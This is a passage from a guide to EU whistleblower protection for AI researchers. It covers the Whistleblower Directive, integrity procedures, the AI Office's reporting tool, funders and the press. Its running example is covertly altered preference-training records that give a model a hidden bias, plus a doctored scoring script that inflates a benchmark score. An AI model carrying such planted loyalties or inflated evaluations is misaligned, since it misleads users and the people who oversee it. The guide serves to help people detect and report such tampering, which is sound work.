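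EU agencies and joint undertakings are also expected to adopt the Commission's draft rules. One joint undertaking, EuroHPC, provides supercomputers on which European groups train AI models. A company's employee who works on such a machine as a contractor would normally rely on national law. The Directive can also protect EU officials who report a breach they came across in work outside their EU employment.

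International research organisations such as CERN and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory have legal immunity, so staff generally cannot sue them in a national court over a dismissal. Both send staff disputes to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which applies the employer's own rules. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), two men who had worked at the European Space Agency complained that immunity had denied them access to a court. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the immunity, largely because they had reasonable alternatives, including the agency's appeals board. A researcher at such a body would therefore benefit from reading its staff rules before reporting, because the host country's law may not protect them.

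### What studies of the national laws found

*Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* (Nowers, 2026) recounts that only four countries carried out the Directive by the December 2021 deadline and that the Commission opened proceedings against 24. The Court of Justice later fined six of the 24, including Germany, for the delay.

The Commission's report of July 2024 examined the text of national laws because it was too early to judge how they worked. According to Nowers and Terracol's *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* (2026), the report found that some countries had narrowed the scope of their laws, made it harder to report directly to an authority, or made protection depend on motive. In 2026 the Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* recorded no enforcement action yet over such failures, as distinct from late adoption of the laws.

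The most detailed comparison is the Government Accountability Project's study of April 2026, which scored every country against 20 standards. The average score was 14.2. Cyprus and Romania scored highest with 18, and Germany scored lowest with 10. Germany got full marks for the range of subjects its law covers but zero on eight other standards, including interim relief, compensation and legal costs. The law may therefore cover a researcher in Germany who still struggles to recover their losses.

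France, Ireland, Germany and the Netherlands all scored zero on the burden of proof. These scores partly reflect the Directive's unclear wording and may make the laws look weaker than they are. French law requires an employer to prove that its decision was "duly justified", the Directive's own phrase. The study's separate list of countries with diluted rules includes Germany and Ireland but not France or the Netherlands. The four countries differ more on interim relief. Ireland met the standard, France partly met it, and Germany and the Netherlands did not.

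These scores rate the text of the laws. Two other studies from 2026, which Nowers summarises, looked at how the laws work in practice. Rebegea and Terracol found that penalties ranged from €15 to €1 million and that authorities rarely imposed them. The VoiceGuard project interviewed 16 whistleblowers and 32 professionals, such as lawyers and judges, in six countries. In Luxembourg, 60% of respondents felt protected from retaliation, compared with 12.5% in the other five countries. With so few whistleblowers, 60% could be three people out of five, so this is weak evidence about Luxembourg. But it is still a reason not to rely on the scores, because Luxembourg's law got only 13.

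More than half of the 74 responses to the Commission's first call for evidence came from individual whistleblowers, many of whom described bad experiences. Nowers and Terracol report that most of these whistleblowers were from Ireland, even though it has one of the highest-scoring laws. Ireland has had a general whistleblower law since 2014, so more people there may have tried to use it. The responses are not evidence that Irish whistleblowers fare worse than others.

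### The Commission's evaluation

The Directive requires the Commission to evaluate how it works and consider changes. The Commission held a public consultation from January to April 2026, and Nowers expected the final report by the end of the year. The report does not seem to have appeared by early December. On 27 November, national experts in Brussels were still discussing preliminary findings of the study on which it will draw, according to *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev* (Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije, 2026), a notice from Slovenia's anti-corruption authority.

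Supporters of whistleblowers disagree about whether to change the Directive. NEIWA wants it to cover serious wrongdoing in general, including breaches of national law. It also wants corruption named explicitly, because some organisations have ignored reports about it. Naming corruption would matter if, for example, the favoured company had bribed an annotator to alter the records. Transparency International's *All European countries failing to effectively protect whistleblowers* argues instead that governments should repair national laws and leave the Directive unchanged. Nowers and Terracol fear that once legislators reopen the text, business groups will use the chance to weaken it.

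The Directive does not require countries to protect people who report a hidden alteration that breaks no listed rule, so better enforcement would achieve little in these cases. Either the EU or the individual country has to widen the scope. Most countries have already done so to some extent, so national reform in the remaining ones looks like the safer course, but nobody can compel them to act.

Organisations with 50 or more workers must generally set up an internal reporting channel. Nowers and Terracol expect business groups to press for raising this threshold to 250, which would affect small research organisations most. The institute in the example has 300 staff and would still need a channel, but a non-profit with 60 staff that publishes training data could close its own.

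## Reporting inside the institute

A researcher who finds altered preference records and an inflated score could report them to two offices in the institute. The Whistleblower Directive requires an internal channel for reporting breaches of law. Universities and research institutes also have integrity procedures for examining allegations of invented or distorted results. A researcher who complains only to the integrity office may not receive the Directive's protection against retaliation.

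### The channel that the Directive requires

Article 8 of the Directive requires private organisations with 50 or more workers to set up an internal reporting channel. Public bodies need one whatever their size, although member states may exempt those with fewer than 50 workers. The threshold applies to the legal entity, so ten researchers in a company of 500 have a channel even if their unit has no rules. Private organisations with 50 to 249 workers may share the staff who receive and investigate reports. A non-profit with 30 workers normally needs no channel, but its staff can report directly to an authority.

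The organisation must open the channel to its own workers, and may also open it to freelancers, volunteers and suppliers' staff. An annotator employed by a supplier might therefore have to use the supplier's channel, if the supplier is large enough to be required to have one. Some institutions open theirs more widely. At the University of Paderborn in Germany, anyone in contact with the university can report a breach, by name or anonymously, according to its page *Hinweisgebersystem*.

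Article 9 requires the institute to keep confidential the identity of the reporting person and of anyone else the report mentions. The institute must acknowledge the report within seven days, appoint an impartial person or department to follow it up, and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. If the researcher reports on 1 March and the institute acknowledges the report on 8 March, feedback is due by 8 June. If the institute sends no acknowledgement, the three months run from the end of the seven days.

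Feedback means telling the person who made the report what the institute has done or plans to do, and why. Article 9 sets no date for ending the investigation, so the institute could meet the feedback deadline by explaining that it has hired an outside expert who will finish in the autumn.

The Directive does not define "impartial". In the example, the handler cannot be the group leader or someone who answers to the group leader. A lawyer in the central administration might be impartial but unable to read a scoring script, and the obvious colleague to ask for help may work in the same group. The institute can avoid this problem by paying an outside provider to run the channel, which Article 8 allows, or by finding a technical expert elsewhere.

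### How a research integrity case proceeds

Integrity procedures vary between countries, but most share some principles. *The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* (2023), from ALLEA, the federation of European academies, requires investigators to presume the accused innocent, declare conflicts of interest and see the case through to a conclusion. The accused must receive full details of the allegation and a fair chance to answer. Institutions must also ensure that reporting does not endanger the whistleblower's career. The code is a framework for self-regulation, but it binds institutions and researchers who accept money from the EU's research programmes, according to a handbook on whistleblowers from the European Network of Research Integrity Offices (ENRIO, 2023).

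In Germany, the accused researcher's institution usually investigates and decides the case. The DFG, the country's largest research funder, describes the steps in *Procedure Guidelines for Good Research Practice* (2023). The complainant goes to an ombudsperson, an experienced researcher outside the institution's management who gives confidential advice and mediates. The ombudsperson must not tell the accused person's superior about the complaint. If the suspicion seems well founded, or the ombudsperson cannot tell, the case goes to a commission made up mostly of researchers. The commission hears both sides, and only it can rule that misconduct occurred. If it finds misconduct, the management chooses a penalty, ranging from a reprimand to dismissal.

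In Denmark, a complaint of research misconduct goes first to the institution, but the Danish Board on Research Misconduct decides the case. The Danish National Research Foundation's *Research Integrity* stresses that institutions must not deal with alleged misconduct internally. They check whether the case qualifies, write a report on the facts and send it to the board, which consists of a high court judge and eight to ten researchers. Institutions handle only the lesser cases themselves, which Danish law calls questionable research practice.

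The Danish system is better when the accused is important to the institution, such as a group leader who brings in large grants. But the institution still writes the factual account that the board starts from, so a biased account could do damage early on. German institutions can reduce their own conflict of interest by adding outside experts to the commission, which the DFG considers indispensable at small institutions.

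In Germany, a complainant who is unhappy with the local ombudsperson cannot take the same matter to the national ombuds committee, because the DFG recognises no "stages of appeal". After the commission's decision, both sides have only legal remedies. This mostly helps the accused, who can challenge a penalty in court, while a complainant may struggle to show that the decision violated their own rights. In the Netherlands, either side can ask a national integrity board for its opinion.

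### Whether the two changes are research misconduct

The doctored scoring script, which omits 50 wrong answers, fits the definition of research misconduct almost exactly. ALLEA's definition of falsification includes "changing, omitting, or suppressing data or results without justification", and it counts code and software as research results. The Danish definition requires the omission to make the research misleading. The omission does so if the institute publishes 80% as the result on the whole test. If the paper had stated that the script excluded 50 answers it could not read, readers might have criticised the method, but the exclusion would not have been falsification.

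Altering the preference records also counts as falsification under ALLEA's definition, which includes manipulating research materials. German rules are more specific. The German Rectors' Conference (HRK) model statutes of 2022, which the DFG reproduces, list falsifying other people's research data and sabotaging software that others need for research as misconduct. The sabotage provision would cover what ByteDance accuses its intern of doing.

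Finding someone the procedure covers is harder. The model statutes apply to people who do research at the university, and the Danish board considers only researchers who contributed to the scientific work in question. A programmer at the annotation firm probably falls outside both. The institute could sue the firm for breach of contract, but its integrity commission could not punish the firm's staff.

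A complaint about the group leader can succeed even if nobody learns who at the firm changed the records. Under the German model statutes, a person who acts intentionally or with gross negligence commits misconduct by co-authoring a publication that contains false information or by neglecting supervision. ALLEA also condemns using seniority to encourage violations and ignoring violations by others. A newer version of the statutes, HRK (2026), requires universities to counter abuse of power within research groups.

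In both countries, gross negligence is enough for misconduct. If the firm's script dropped the questions through carelessness, and a researcher at the institute published the score without the most basic check, that could be misconduct even though it isn't covert manipulation.

The timing of a complaint matters more in Denmark, where the board can act only on a scientific product, such as a paper or a doctoral thesis. A technical report released with the model would probably qualify, but an internal presentation would not. The German statutes cover false statements in any context relevant to research, including reports to funders, so a commission could act before publication.

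### Whether an integrity complaint earns legal protection

The Directive protects a person who makes an integrity complaint only if the complaint concerns a breach that the Directive covers and goes to an office that qualifies as a reporting channel under it. ENRIO acknowledges that research misconduct does not fall directly under EU law, so only some complaints concern a covered breach, such as one about a false score in an EU grant report.

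The need to reach the right office is easier to overlook. A complaint to an integrity office, like the conversation with the group leader, may fall outside the official channels, as Badura (2023) stresses for German research institutions in *Zum Schutz von Whistleblowern*. An ombudsperson is a designated reporting office only if the institute has also given them that role. Rixen (2025) notes that it is also difficult in Germany to separate the work of ombudspersons from that of personnel departments and offices for other kinds of misconduct. Doctoral students can hardly be expected to know these boundaries if specialists find them difficult.

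The DFG's advice not to ask several institutions to assess the same suspicion at once could make the problem worse. It seems intended to avoid parallel integrity inquiries, so it should not stop anyone from also using the legal channel. But a researcher who took it literally might report only to the ombudsperson, later lose their contract and find that the burden of proof had never shifted to the employer. It is safer to send the same dated report to both the ombudsperson and the legal channel, and to tell each that the other has received it.

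Integrity rules also provide some protection, which is most useful when the conduct is not a breach listed in the Directive. Under the DFG's code of conduct, a complaint should not harm the complainant's career, including their chances of a contract extension. Institutions must adopt the code in a binding form to receive DFG funding. ENRIO suggests moving a whistleblower to another supervisor or extending their deadlines, if the whistleblower agrees. However, the DFG code does not reverse the burden of proof and, unlike the Directive, it requires good faith.

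The two systems also protect the complainant's identity differently. A German integrity office may reveal it if the accused cannot otherwise defend themselves properly, but must first let the complainant withdraw the complaint. An institute that receives the same report through both channels should follow the Directive's stricter rule on consent.

Neither the Directive nor the German code guarantees that an office will accept anonymous reports. The Directive leaves the decision to member states, and in Germany each institution decides for its own integrity procedure. The DFG accepts anonymous reports in its own procedure and recognises in *FAQ on complainants and respondents* that they are often the only option for people who depend professionally on the accused. ENRIO reports that about a third of those who used the Austrian integrity agency's online platform in 2021 stayed anonymous and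 that very few abused the option. Some gave their names later, once they understood the procedure. Anonymity would not help the postdoctoral researcher in the example much, because they have already raised the complaint with the group leader in person.

### Research units in companies

ALLEA's code applies to private research in principle, but the Danish board can examine purely private work only if the company agrees. A company researcher will therefore usually depend on the Directive's channel and on the company's own policy.

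Developers of the most powerful models may also have signed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025), which independent experts wrote as a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which applies to models that pose systemic risk and contains the passages on workers who raise concerns.

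In Measure 8.3 of that chapter, signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The measure gives examples of what would indicate one, such as acting on internal reports, reminding workers each year of the company's whistleblower policy, and not retaliating against people who give authorities information about systemic risks. These are only examples, joined by "and/or", so a signatory could keep its promise without publishing a policy.

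The example about retaliation is also narrow. It refers to information for competent authorities, not complaints to a manager, and covers only systemic risks, such as the manipulation of large populations. A hidden loyalty that influenced how millions of people voted might count, but one that only changed which printer a system recommended would not.

The chapter's security appendix is more helpful for covert manipulation. Signatories commit to protecting their models against insider threats. The listed measures include training staff to recognise and report these threats, and checking training data for signs of tampering. A researcher at one of these companies could report altered preference records as a security incident, which might bring a faster response than a compliance complaint. The researcher should also use the legal channel, because a message to the security team may not count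 as an internal report under the Directive.

Companies with staff in California may also be subject to the state's SB 53. According to METR (2026), a US group that evaluates AI models, the law protects whistleblowers at developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest developers must also give certain safety staff an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on any investigation, whereas the Directive allows three months. An employee of the same company in Paris would normally have to rely on French law.

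There is little public evidence of how well companies' internal policies work. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, reported that Anthropic had given up non-disparagement clauses, which stop departing staff from criticising a former employer, in its severance agreements. It knew of no publicly reported retaliation at Anthropic between its summer 2025 index and that November. The lack of reports is weak evidence, because complaints may stay private whether a company resolves them well or suppresses them. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, argues in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that strong channels at regulators lead companies to improve their own. This is plausible, because a company that wants to hear about problems before the regulator does has a reason to make its channel trustworthy.

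### Whether to report internally first

The Directive does not require people to report internally first. Under Article 7, member states must encourage internal reporting where the organisation can deal with the breach effectively and the person believes there is no risk of retaliation. ENRIO lists reporting internally first as one of three principles on which a whistleblower's protection depends. This overstates what the Directive requires, although some national laws do limit the choice between internal and external reporting.

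The main argument for reporting inside the institute first is speed. The institute can postpone a release on the day it receives the report, before anyone has downloaded the model, and decline to use the firm's next batch of records. It controls the edit history and the access logs, and its contract with the firm may entitle it to the firm's internal messages. An outside authority would first have to decide whether the case was its responsibility and then request this evidence. An internal check might also reveal an innocent explanation within an afternoon, before the accusation damaged anyone's reputation.

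The group leader already knows about both changes and has told the researcher to stay quiet. Someone with control over the group's storage could delete the annotators' original choices, or quietly correct the script so that the 80% looked like an old mistake. Evidence can also be lost unintentionally, because many computer systems delete access logs automatically. If the institute's system keeps them for 60 days, the institute could give feedback on time and still have lost the record of who opened the files. The DFG's code generally calls for storing the data behind published results for ten years, but this does not apply to access logs.

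ENRIO admits that institutions sometimes panic and cover up misconduct. A director who has just announced the model to the press may be tempted to cover up its manipulation.

These dangers are a strong reason not to report through the group leader, but a weaker reason to avoid the institute altogether. The group leader is one of 300 staff, and nothing in the example suggests that the director or the reporting office is involved. The researcher should probably go directly to the designated office and ask it to copy the records, script and logs before anyone informs the group leader. This would be fair to the group leader, who has a right to answer the allegation but not to be warned before investigators secure the evidence.

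The researcher would do better to go straight to an authority if the handler is close to the group leader, or if the director knew about the false score. The same applies if a week passes without an acknowledgement and the model is about to be released.

### What makes a technical report checkable

The first reader of the report may be a lawyer or a personnel officer, so the opening page should explain in ordinary language what is wrong and why it matters. The rest should allow an engineer from outside the group to check the claims without the author's help. The DFG asks complainants for the type, place and time of the suspected misconduct, the names of the accused and any witnesses, the funding involved and supporting documents. For an AI system, the most useful records are these:

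| Record | What to include | In the institute example |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | When files arrived or changed, and who learned of the problem when | Delivery of the preference records, first use of the script, the conversation with the group leader |
| File versions | The exact version of each file, its cryptographic hash and its edit history | The delivered records, the annotators' original choices, the script and the model's saved answers |
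| Access logs | Which accounts opened or changed the files, or which logs the institute should secure | Logs for the shared storage and for the firm's upload account |
| A repeatable test | The input, the steps and the expected result | The script gives 80%; with the 50 questions restored, the score is 76% |

A hash can show that a file has not changed since the researcher calculated the hash, but not that the file was genuine at that point, so it helps to give the hash to the reporting office early. A log identifies an account, but not the person using it. The scoring test should use the model's saved answers, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second run, which might shift the score slightly.

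For the preference data, the researcher should list the 250 records with the original and delivered choice for each, and add a random sample of other records for comparison. All 250 changes favour the company. If random errors were as likely to hurt the company as to help it, the probability of this would be less than one in 10⁷⁵. This rules out random errors, but not a systematic fault, such as a conversion program that swapped the two answers in one batch. The researcher should obtain all this material only in ways the law allows.

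The conversation with the group leader also needs a record, and a private note written and dated the same day would be better than a shared one. ENRIO warns against recording people without their permission and suggests taking notes and emailing them to everyone present for confirmation. That is sensible after an ordinary meeting, but here the email would warn the group leader that a complaint was coming.

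ENRIO also advises whistleblowers to separate facts from assumptions and to consider whether the cause could be an honest error. The report can name the group leader and identify the firm as the supplier, but it should not name any individual at the firm. It should state that the effect on the model's advice is untested. It should also mention that the script may simply skip answers it cannot read, since that is likely to be the group leader's first explanation.

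## Reporting to authorities, funders and the public

No single outside authority deals with every kind of covert manipulation. The AI Office enforces the AI Act for certain models and systems, data protection authorities deal with personal data, and the EU's anti-fraud office investigates the misuse of EU money. The postdoctoral researcher in the institute example might need to report to two of these authorities, or might find that none of them can act.

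### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

In November 2025, the AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool where people can submit a report and supporting documents in any official EU language, with or without giving their name. According to the European Commission, each person gets a secure inbox, where they can follow the report's progress and answer questions while remaining anonymous. This is useful for a technical report, because an official who cannot reproduce the 76% score will want to ask how the researcher calculated it.

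The tool is only open to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission's list of people who may have such a connection, which includes current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and board members. AIWI thinks suppliers qualify too, so an annotator could probably report the institute that buys the data. People outside the EU can also use the tool, but they don't get the EU's protection against retaliation.

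According to eucrim, the AI Office promises to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days and to say within fourteen whether it can handle the case. Feedback should follow within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. Fourteen working days is nearly three weeks, so an institute that is about to release a model could do so before the whistleblower learns whether the Office can handle the case.

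According to AIWI, three staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. The group, which advised on drafting these rules, thinks they are stricter than those of the Commission's earlier channels but acknowledges that it cannot verify how they work in practice.

The Directive defines a competent authority as a national one, which the AI Office is not. However, Article 6(4) protects people who report a covered breach to a relevant EU body under the same conditions as people who report to a national authority. The AI Office's reporting tool also accepts reports on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", so a person could submit a report that falls outside the Directive and not be protected by it.

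#### When a research institute is a provider

The tool is most useful to a researcher whose institute counts as the provider of a general-purpose model. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), an organisation is the provider if it develops such a model and uploads it to a repository hosted by someone else. The guidelines give a first upload to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market. This supports Wernick and Meding's view that publishing weights can bring academics under the AI Act, though the guidelines also repeat the condition that the supply must be part of a commercial activity. If several organisations develop a model together, the coordinator is usually the provider. In a project like Soofi S, with its twelve affiliations, a researcher at one partner might therefore have to report on a provider that is not their employer.

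The size of the model matters too. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Many institutes train models above this threshold. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per weight for each token of training text. The smaller of the first two Apertus models has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, about seven times the threshold.

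Under the guidelines, an institute that adapts somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant, which normally means using more than a third of the computation that trained the original. Suppose the institute in the example had started from a model the size of the smaller Apertus and trained it on the 1,000,000 preference records, each about 1,000 tokens long. By the same estimate, one pass through the records would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations. The threshold would be 2.4 × 10²³, about 5,000 times as much. The institute would therefore not be the model's provider, and the altered records would fall outside the duties that the AI Office enforces for such models.

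The researcher should first find out who trained the base model. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind the courts.

#### Powers and limits

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office could now demand access to the most advanced models. Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, had found the Office very cooperative until then. The news site PPC Land reports that the amended AI Act provides for inspections and for daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. A public institute may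 have little turnover in the usual sense, so these penalties threaten companies more.

Staff numbers are a more practical limit. Stan puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports the Commission's own figures of more than 140 staff overall and over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The office supervises some of the world's largest companies, so an inflated test score at a medium-sized institute is unlikely to be its first priority.

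The Commission does not seem to have published how many reports the tool has received. AI CERTs, a certification company, found no public figures in early 2026. For comparison, it says the Commission's whistleblower tool for the Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest online platforms, received 20 reports in 2024. The Commission's antitrust channel has received about 100 messages a year since 2017. Both are older and deal with well-known companies, so a few dozen AI reports a year would not be surprising.

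### The two complaint channels

The AI Office also runs a complaint tool, which any person or organisation can use, even without a professional connection. According to the European Commission, complainants must give their name and contact details, and the complaint must concern an AI system under the AI Office's exclusive control. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* explains that these are mainly systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines.

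A customer who suspects that a chatbot steers people towards one brand could use the complaint tool if the same developer made both the chatbot and its model. The tool excludes complaints under Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of model providers, so it would not cover a report of a false score in a model's technical documentation. An employee could report this through the whistleblower tool, which covers both models and systems.

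The third channel is for businesses that build AI systems on someone else's general-purpose model. A start-up that built a product on the institute's model and later learned that the model's real score was 76% could complain here, provided the institute had a duty to document the score. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires a signed form that explains why the complainant qualifies. PPC Land points out that the Commission keeps these files for ten years after closing them, and that the accused party can see the file when defending itself. This may deter a small firm that depends on the model.

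Neither complaint channel has published deadlines like those of the whistleblower tool. An insider who used one by mistake would also give up anonymity needlessly.

### National authorities

Every EU country must designate authorities to receive external reports. Some have one central office, while others divide the work by subject. In those countries, a report about a medical device goes to the medicines regulator and one about hidden advertising goes to the consumer authority. Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, each authority must accept reports in writing and orally, and in person on request. It must also publish its contact details and procedures on its website. Each country decides whether its authorities must follow up anonymous reports, as it does for internal reports.

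The authority must acknowledge a report within seven days, unless the person asks it not to or the acknowledgement could expose them. It must give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases, and later communicate the final outcome. An authority that cannot deal with a report must forward it securely to one that can, and tell the person without delay. A researcher who picks the wrong office should therefore not have to start again. But forwarding takes time, and the logs that show who opened the files may disappear in the meantime.

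The Directive does not create a common set of investigative powers. An authority that can search premises under medical device law may have no power to demand a scoring script under any other law. National law may also allow an authority to close a case that is "clearly minor", a real risk for a report about 250 records out of a million. The report should explain on its first page how many people use the model and how the change could affect them. If the authority closes the case on this ground, the person who reported keeps their protection against retaliation.

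Under the AI Act, national authorities supervise most AI systems that the AI Office does not. If the institute put a chatbot online using another developer's model, the national authority would normally handle any breach of the rules for that chatbot. The European Data Protection Supervisor has this role for AI systems that EU institutions use, such as one at the Joint Research Centre. The European Commission warns in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that enforcement will also depend on governments giving their authorities enough resources. When the whistleblower tool opened, Blueprint for Free Speech noted in *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* that the AI Office would advise people when a report about a less powerful system should go to a national agency instead. A researcher who cannot tell which body is responsible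 could therefore reasonably start with the AI Office.

### Data protection authorities and cybersecurity teams

A data protection authority can deal with the altered records if they concern identifiable people. An annotator whose recorded choice someone reversed has a right under the GDPR to complain to the authority about the handling of their own data. If the authority does not tell them about progress or the outcome within three months, they can go to court. The postdoctoral researcher, whose data is not involved, would instead report the breach as a whistleblower.

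These authorities can demand information, enter premises, order an organisation to correct data or stop using it, and impose fines, though each country decides whether they can fine public bodies. People who complain about their own data normally have to identify themselves, while countries differ in how they treat anonymous tips. The main weakness is that these authorities can act only on personal data. They might order the institute to correct the annotators' choices, but they would have no reason to look at the 50 missing test questions.

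Each EU country also has a cybersecurity team (CSIRT) that coordinates reports of vulnerabilities. Anyone can report a flaw, and can do so anonymously. The team contacts the organisation responsible, helps the person who found the flaw, and negotiates when to make it public. EU law sets no fixed deadline for resolving the flaw. This route would suit a researcher who discovered that outsiders could overwrite files in the institute's shared storage, or that a widely used testing program would run hidden code.

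It suits the institute example less well, because the annotation firm did not break into anything. A CSIRT also generally aims to get a problem fixed, not to find out who lied. Reporting to a CSIRT may not count as external reporting under the Directive unless the country has designated that CSIRT to receive such reports. If the flaw is also evidence of a breach, the researcher should send a separate report to a designated authority.

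### Funders and grant fraud

A funder has a direct interest in knowing that a grant report contains a false score. The grant agreement may allow it to audit the project, withhold the next payment, demand money back or exclude the institute from future calls. It can often act on conduct that breaks no listed EU law, because it relies on the contract and its own integrity rules. Some funders, such as the DFG, accept anonymous reports.

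A researcher who reports to a national research funder may not be legally protected from losing their job, because the funder is usually not a competent authority under the Directive. An EU agency that awards research grants is probably a relevant EU body under Article 6(4), so a report to it about a false claim for EU money should qualify for protection. In either case, the funder may ask the institute for an explanation early on. The researcher should ask the funder not to reveal its source, and to request the scoring script and saved answers before mentioning any suspicion.

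If EU money is involved, the researcher can also report to OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office. Anyone can do this, including anonymously through its website. OLAF's investigators can inspect the organisation that received the money and copy its digital records, but OLAF cannot fine or prosecute anyone. It recommends that the Commission recover the money, or that national authorities or the employer of the person investigated take action, and they might not follow its recommendations. The Directive's deadlines for external reports are addressed to national authorities, so a person who reports to OLAF might not receive feedback within three months.

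The European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO) investigates crimes against the EU's budget and prosecutes them in national courts. It generally leaves cases involving less than €10,000 to national prosecutors, and it covers only the countries that have joined, which do not include Denmark. In the version of the example where the final grant payment depended on a score of at least 78%, a payment of €200,000 would be well above the limit. The EPPO would still have to prove that someone intended to deceive the funder, which the script alone does not prove. It can seek searches and witness interviews to establish intent, and the group leader's order to stay quiet would be important evidence.

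OLAF must refer suspected crimes to the EPPO when they fall within the EPPO's responsibility, so a researcher can report to OLAF without first working out how the law classifies the conduct. OLAF is also the better choice for someone who wants to remain anonymous, because a criminal court may need to hear the witness and the defence will want to question them. Neither body is responsible for purely national grants. A national prosecutor might be, though not every country protects people who report directly to one.

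### Charity regulators and the Alan Turing Institute

Many research non-profits are charities, and some countries have a regulator that supervises charities. In August 2025, staff at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, sent a whistleblowing complaint to one such regulator, the Charity Commission for England and Wales. According to the BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse*, they did so after Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding. The complaint accused the institute's leaders of misusing public funds and raised concerns about governance and internal culture, but did not allege that anyone had tampered with an AI system.

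By 5 September the regulator had opened a compliance case and the chief executive, Jean Innes, had announced her resignation, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). Her departure should not be attributed to the complaint, because Kyle had already written to the institute's chair demanding changes and the institute was in the middle of a restructuring. The case does show that research staff can, within weeks, get a charity regulator to look at how their institute is run.

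The Charity Commission received 594 whistleblowing disclosures in the year to March 2026, its highest total so far, according to Civil Society's *Charity whistleblowing disclosures rise to record levels* (2026). It opened 465 compliance cases where disclosures identified a serious risk, and gave formal advice to the trustees of 23 charities. Governance, financial harm and safeguarding accounted for 512 of the disclosures. Employees and former staff made 61% of all disclosures.

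A charity regulator can investigate whether trustees supervised a contractor properly or ignored a warning, but it probably has no staff who can read a scoring script. If a non-profit's director had hidden the false score from the board, the regulator would be a sensible second recipient, and the report should focus on the director's conduct. Some countries have no equivalent body. In Germany, the tax office checks whether an association such as LAION qualifies for charitable status, which is a much narrower question.

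Civil Society's *Whistleblowers urge minister to retract ‘premature’ backing of commission leaders* reports that the Charity Commission asked a senior judge to review how it had handled the cases of two whistleblowers, Lara Hall and Damian Murray. A parliamentary committee had also found the commission in contempt of parliament for trying to block two critical reports by an ombudsman.

### Going to the press or publishing

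Someone who goes to a newspaper or posts the information online has to meet the stricter conditions of Article 15 of the Directive.

The usual route requires the person to have reported to an outside authority, either directly or after an internal report, and to have seen no appropriate action within the time allowed for feedback. An internal report alone is not enough. A researcher who reports to an authority on 1 March would normally have to wait until about 1 June, or 1 September if the authority has a good reason to need six months. The rule is less clear if the authority investigates but reaches a conclusion the researcher thinks is wrong. The authority's action is probably not inappropriate just because the researcher disagrees with the result, but it might be if the authority closed the file without looking at the script.

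A person may publish immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest". The Directive gives emergencies and the risk of irreversible damage as examples. The test could be met if doctors at a hospital are about to rely on a model with a falsified score, but almost certainly not if a model's advice favours one brand of printer. The researcher could argue that the damage from copies already downloaded is irreversible, but a court would probably also ask how serious it was.

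The remaining exception is for people who have reason to think that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation or achieve little, for example because officials might be involved in the breach or somebody might destroy the evidence. The group leader's order to stay quiet gives some grounds for fearing that evidence will be destroyed. But the researcher would need reason to fear that this would happen if they went to an authority. An authority that can secure the files quickly may prevent their destruction, whereas a newspaper article would warn the group leader without securing the files.

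Article 15 does not apply where national rules on freedom of expression already protect people who speak directly to the press. Sweden's constitution contains such rules, which also restrict public employers' attempts to identify a journalist's source. The European Court of Human Rights may offer a further defence, but only after years of litigation.

A researcher who goes public should again release only what reveals the breach, and leave out the annotators' names and any method for altering records without detection. If the model's weights and the test questions are both public, the researcher can avoid disclosing anything confidential, because an independent group can run the test itself and publish a score close to 76%.

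### Support organisations

A researcher who is unsure whether they have found a real problem can get advice before choosing between these routes. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) runs a service called Third Opinion, which takes questions submitted anonymously and without confidential details. AIWI finds independent experts and passes on their answers. The postdoctoral researcher might ask, for example, whether there is ever a good reason for a scoring script to leave out answers it cannot read. AIWI's mission is to support employees of companies at the frontier of AI, so a university researcher should first check whether the service is open to them.

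Conversations with AIWI are not legally privileged, so a court might order their disclosure. AIWI's *Contact Hub* therefore warns people not to include details of their case when asking for a referral. It lists groups that can give legal help, including Protect in the UK, which advises on about 3,000 cases a year, and Whistleblower-Netzwerk in Germany, which offers free legal advice and psychological support. Most of the others work mainly in the United States. For a European employee, a local lawyer is usually the safer first contact, because professional secrecy covers the conversation and the lawyer knows which national authority to use.

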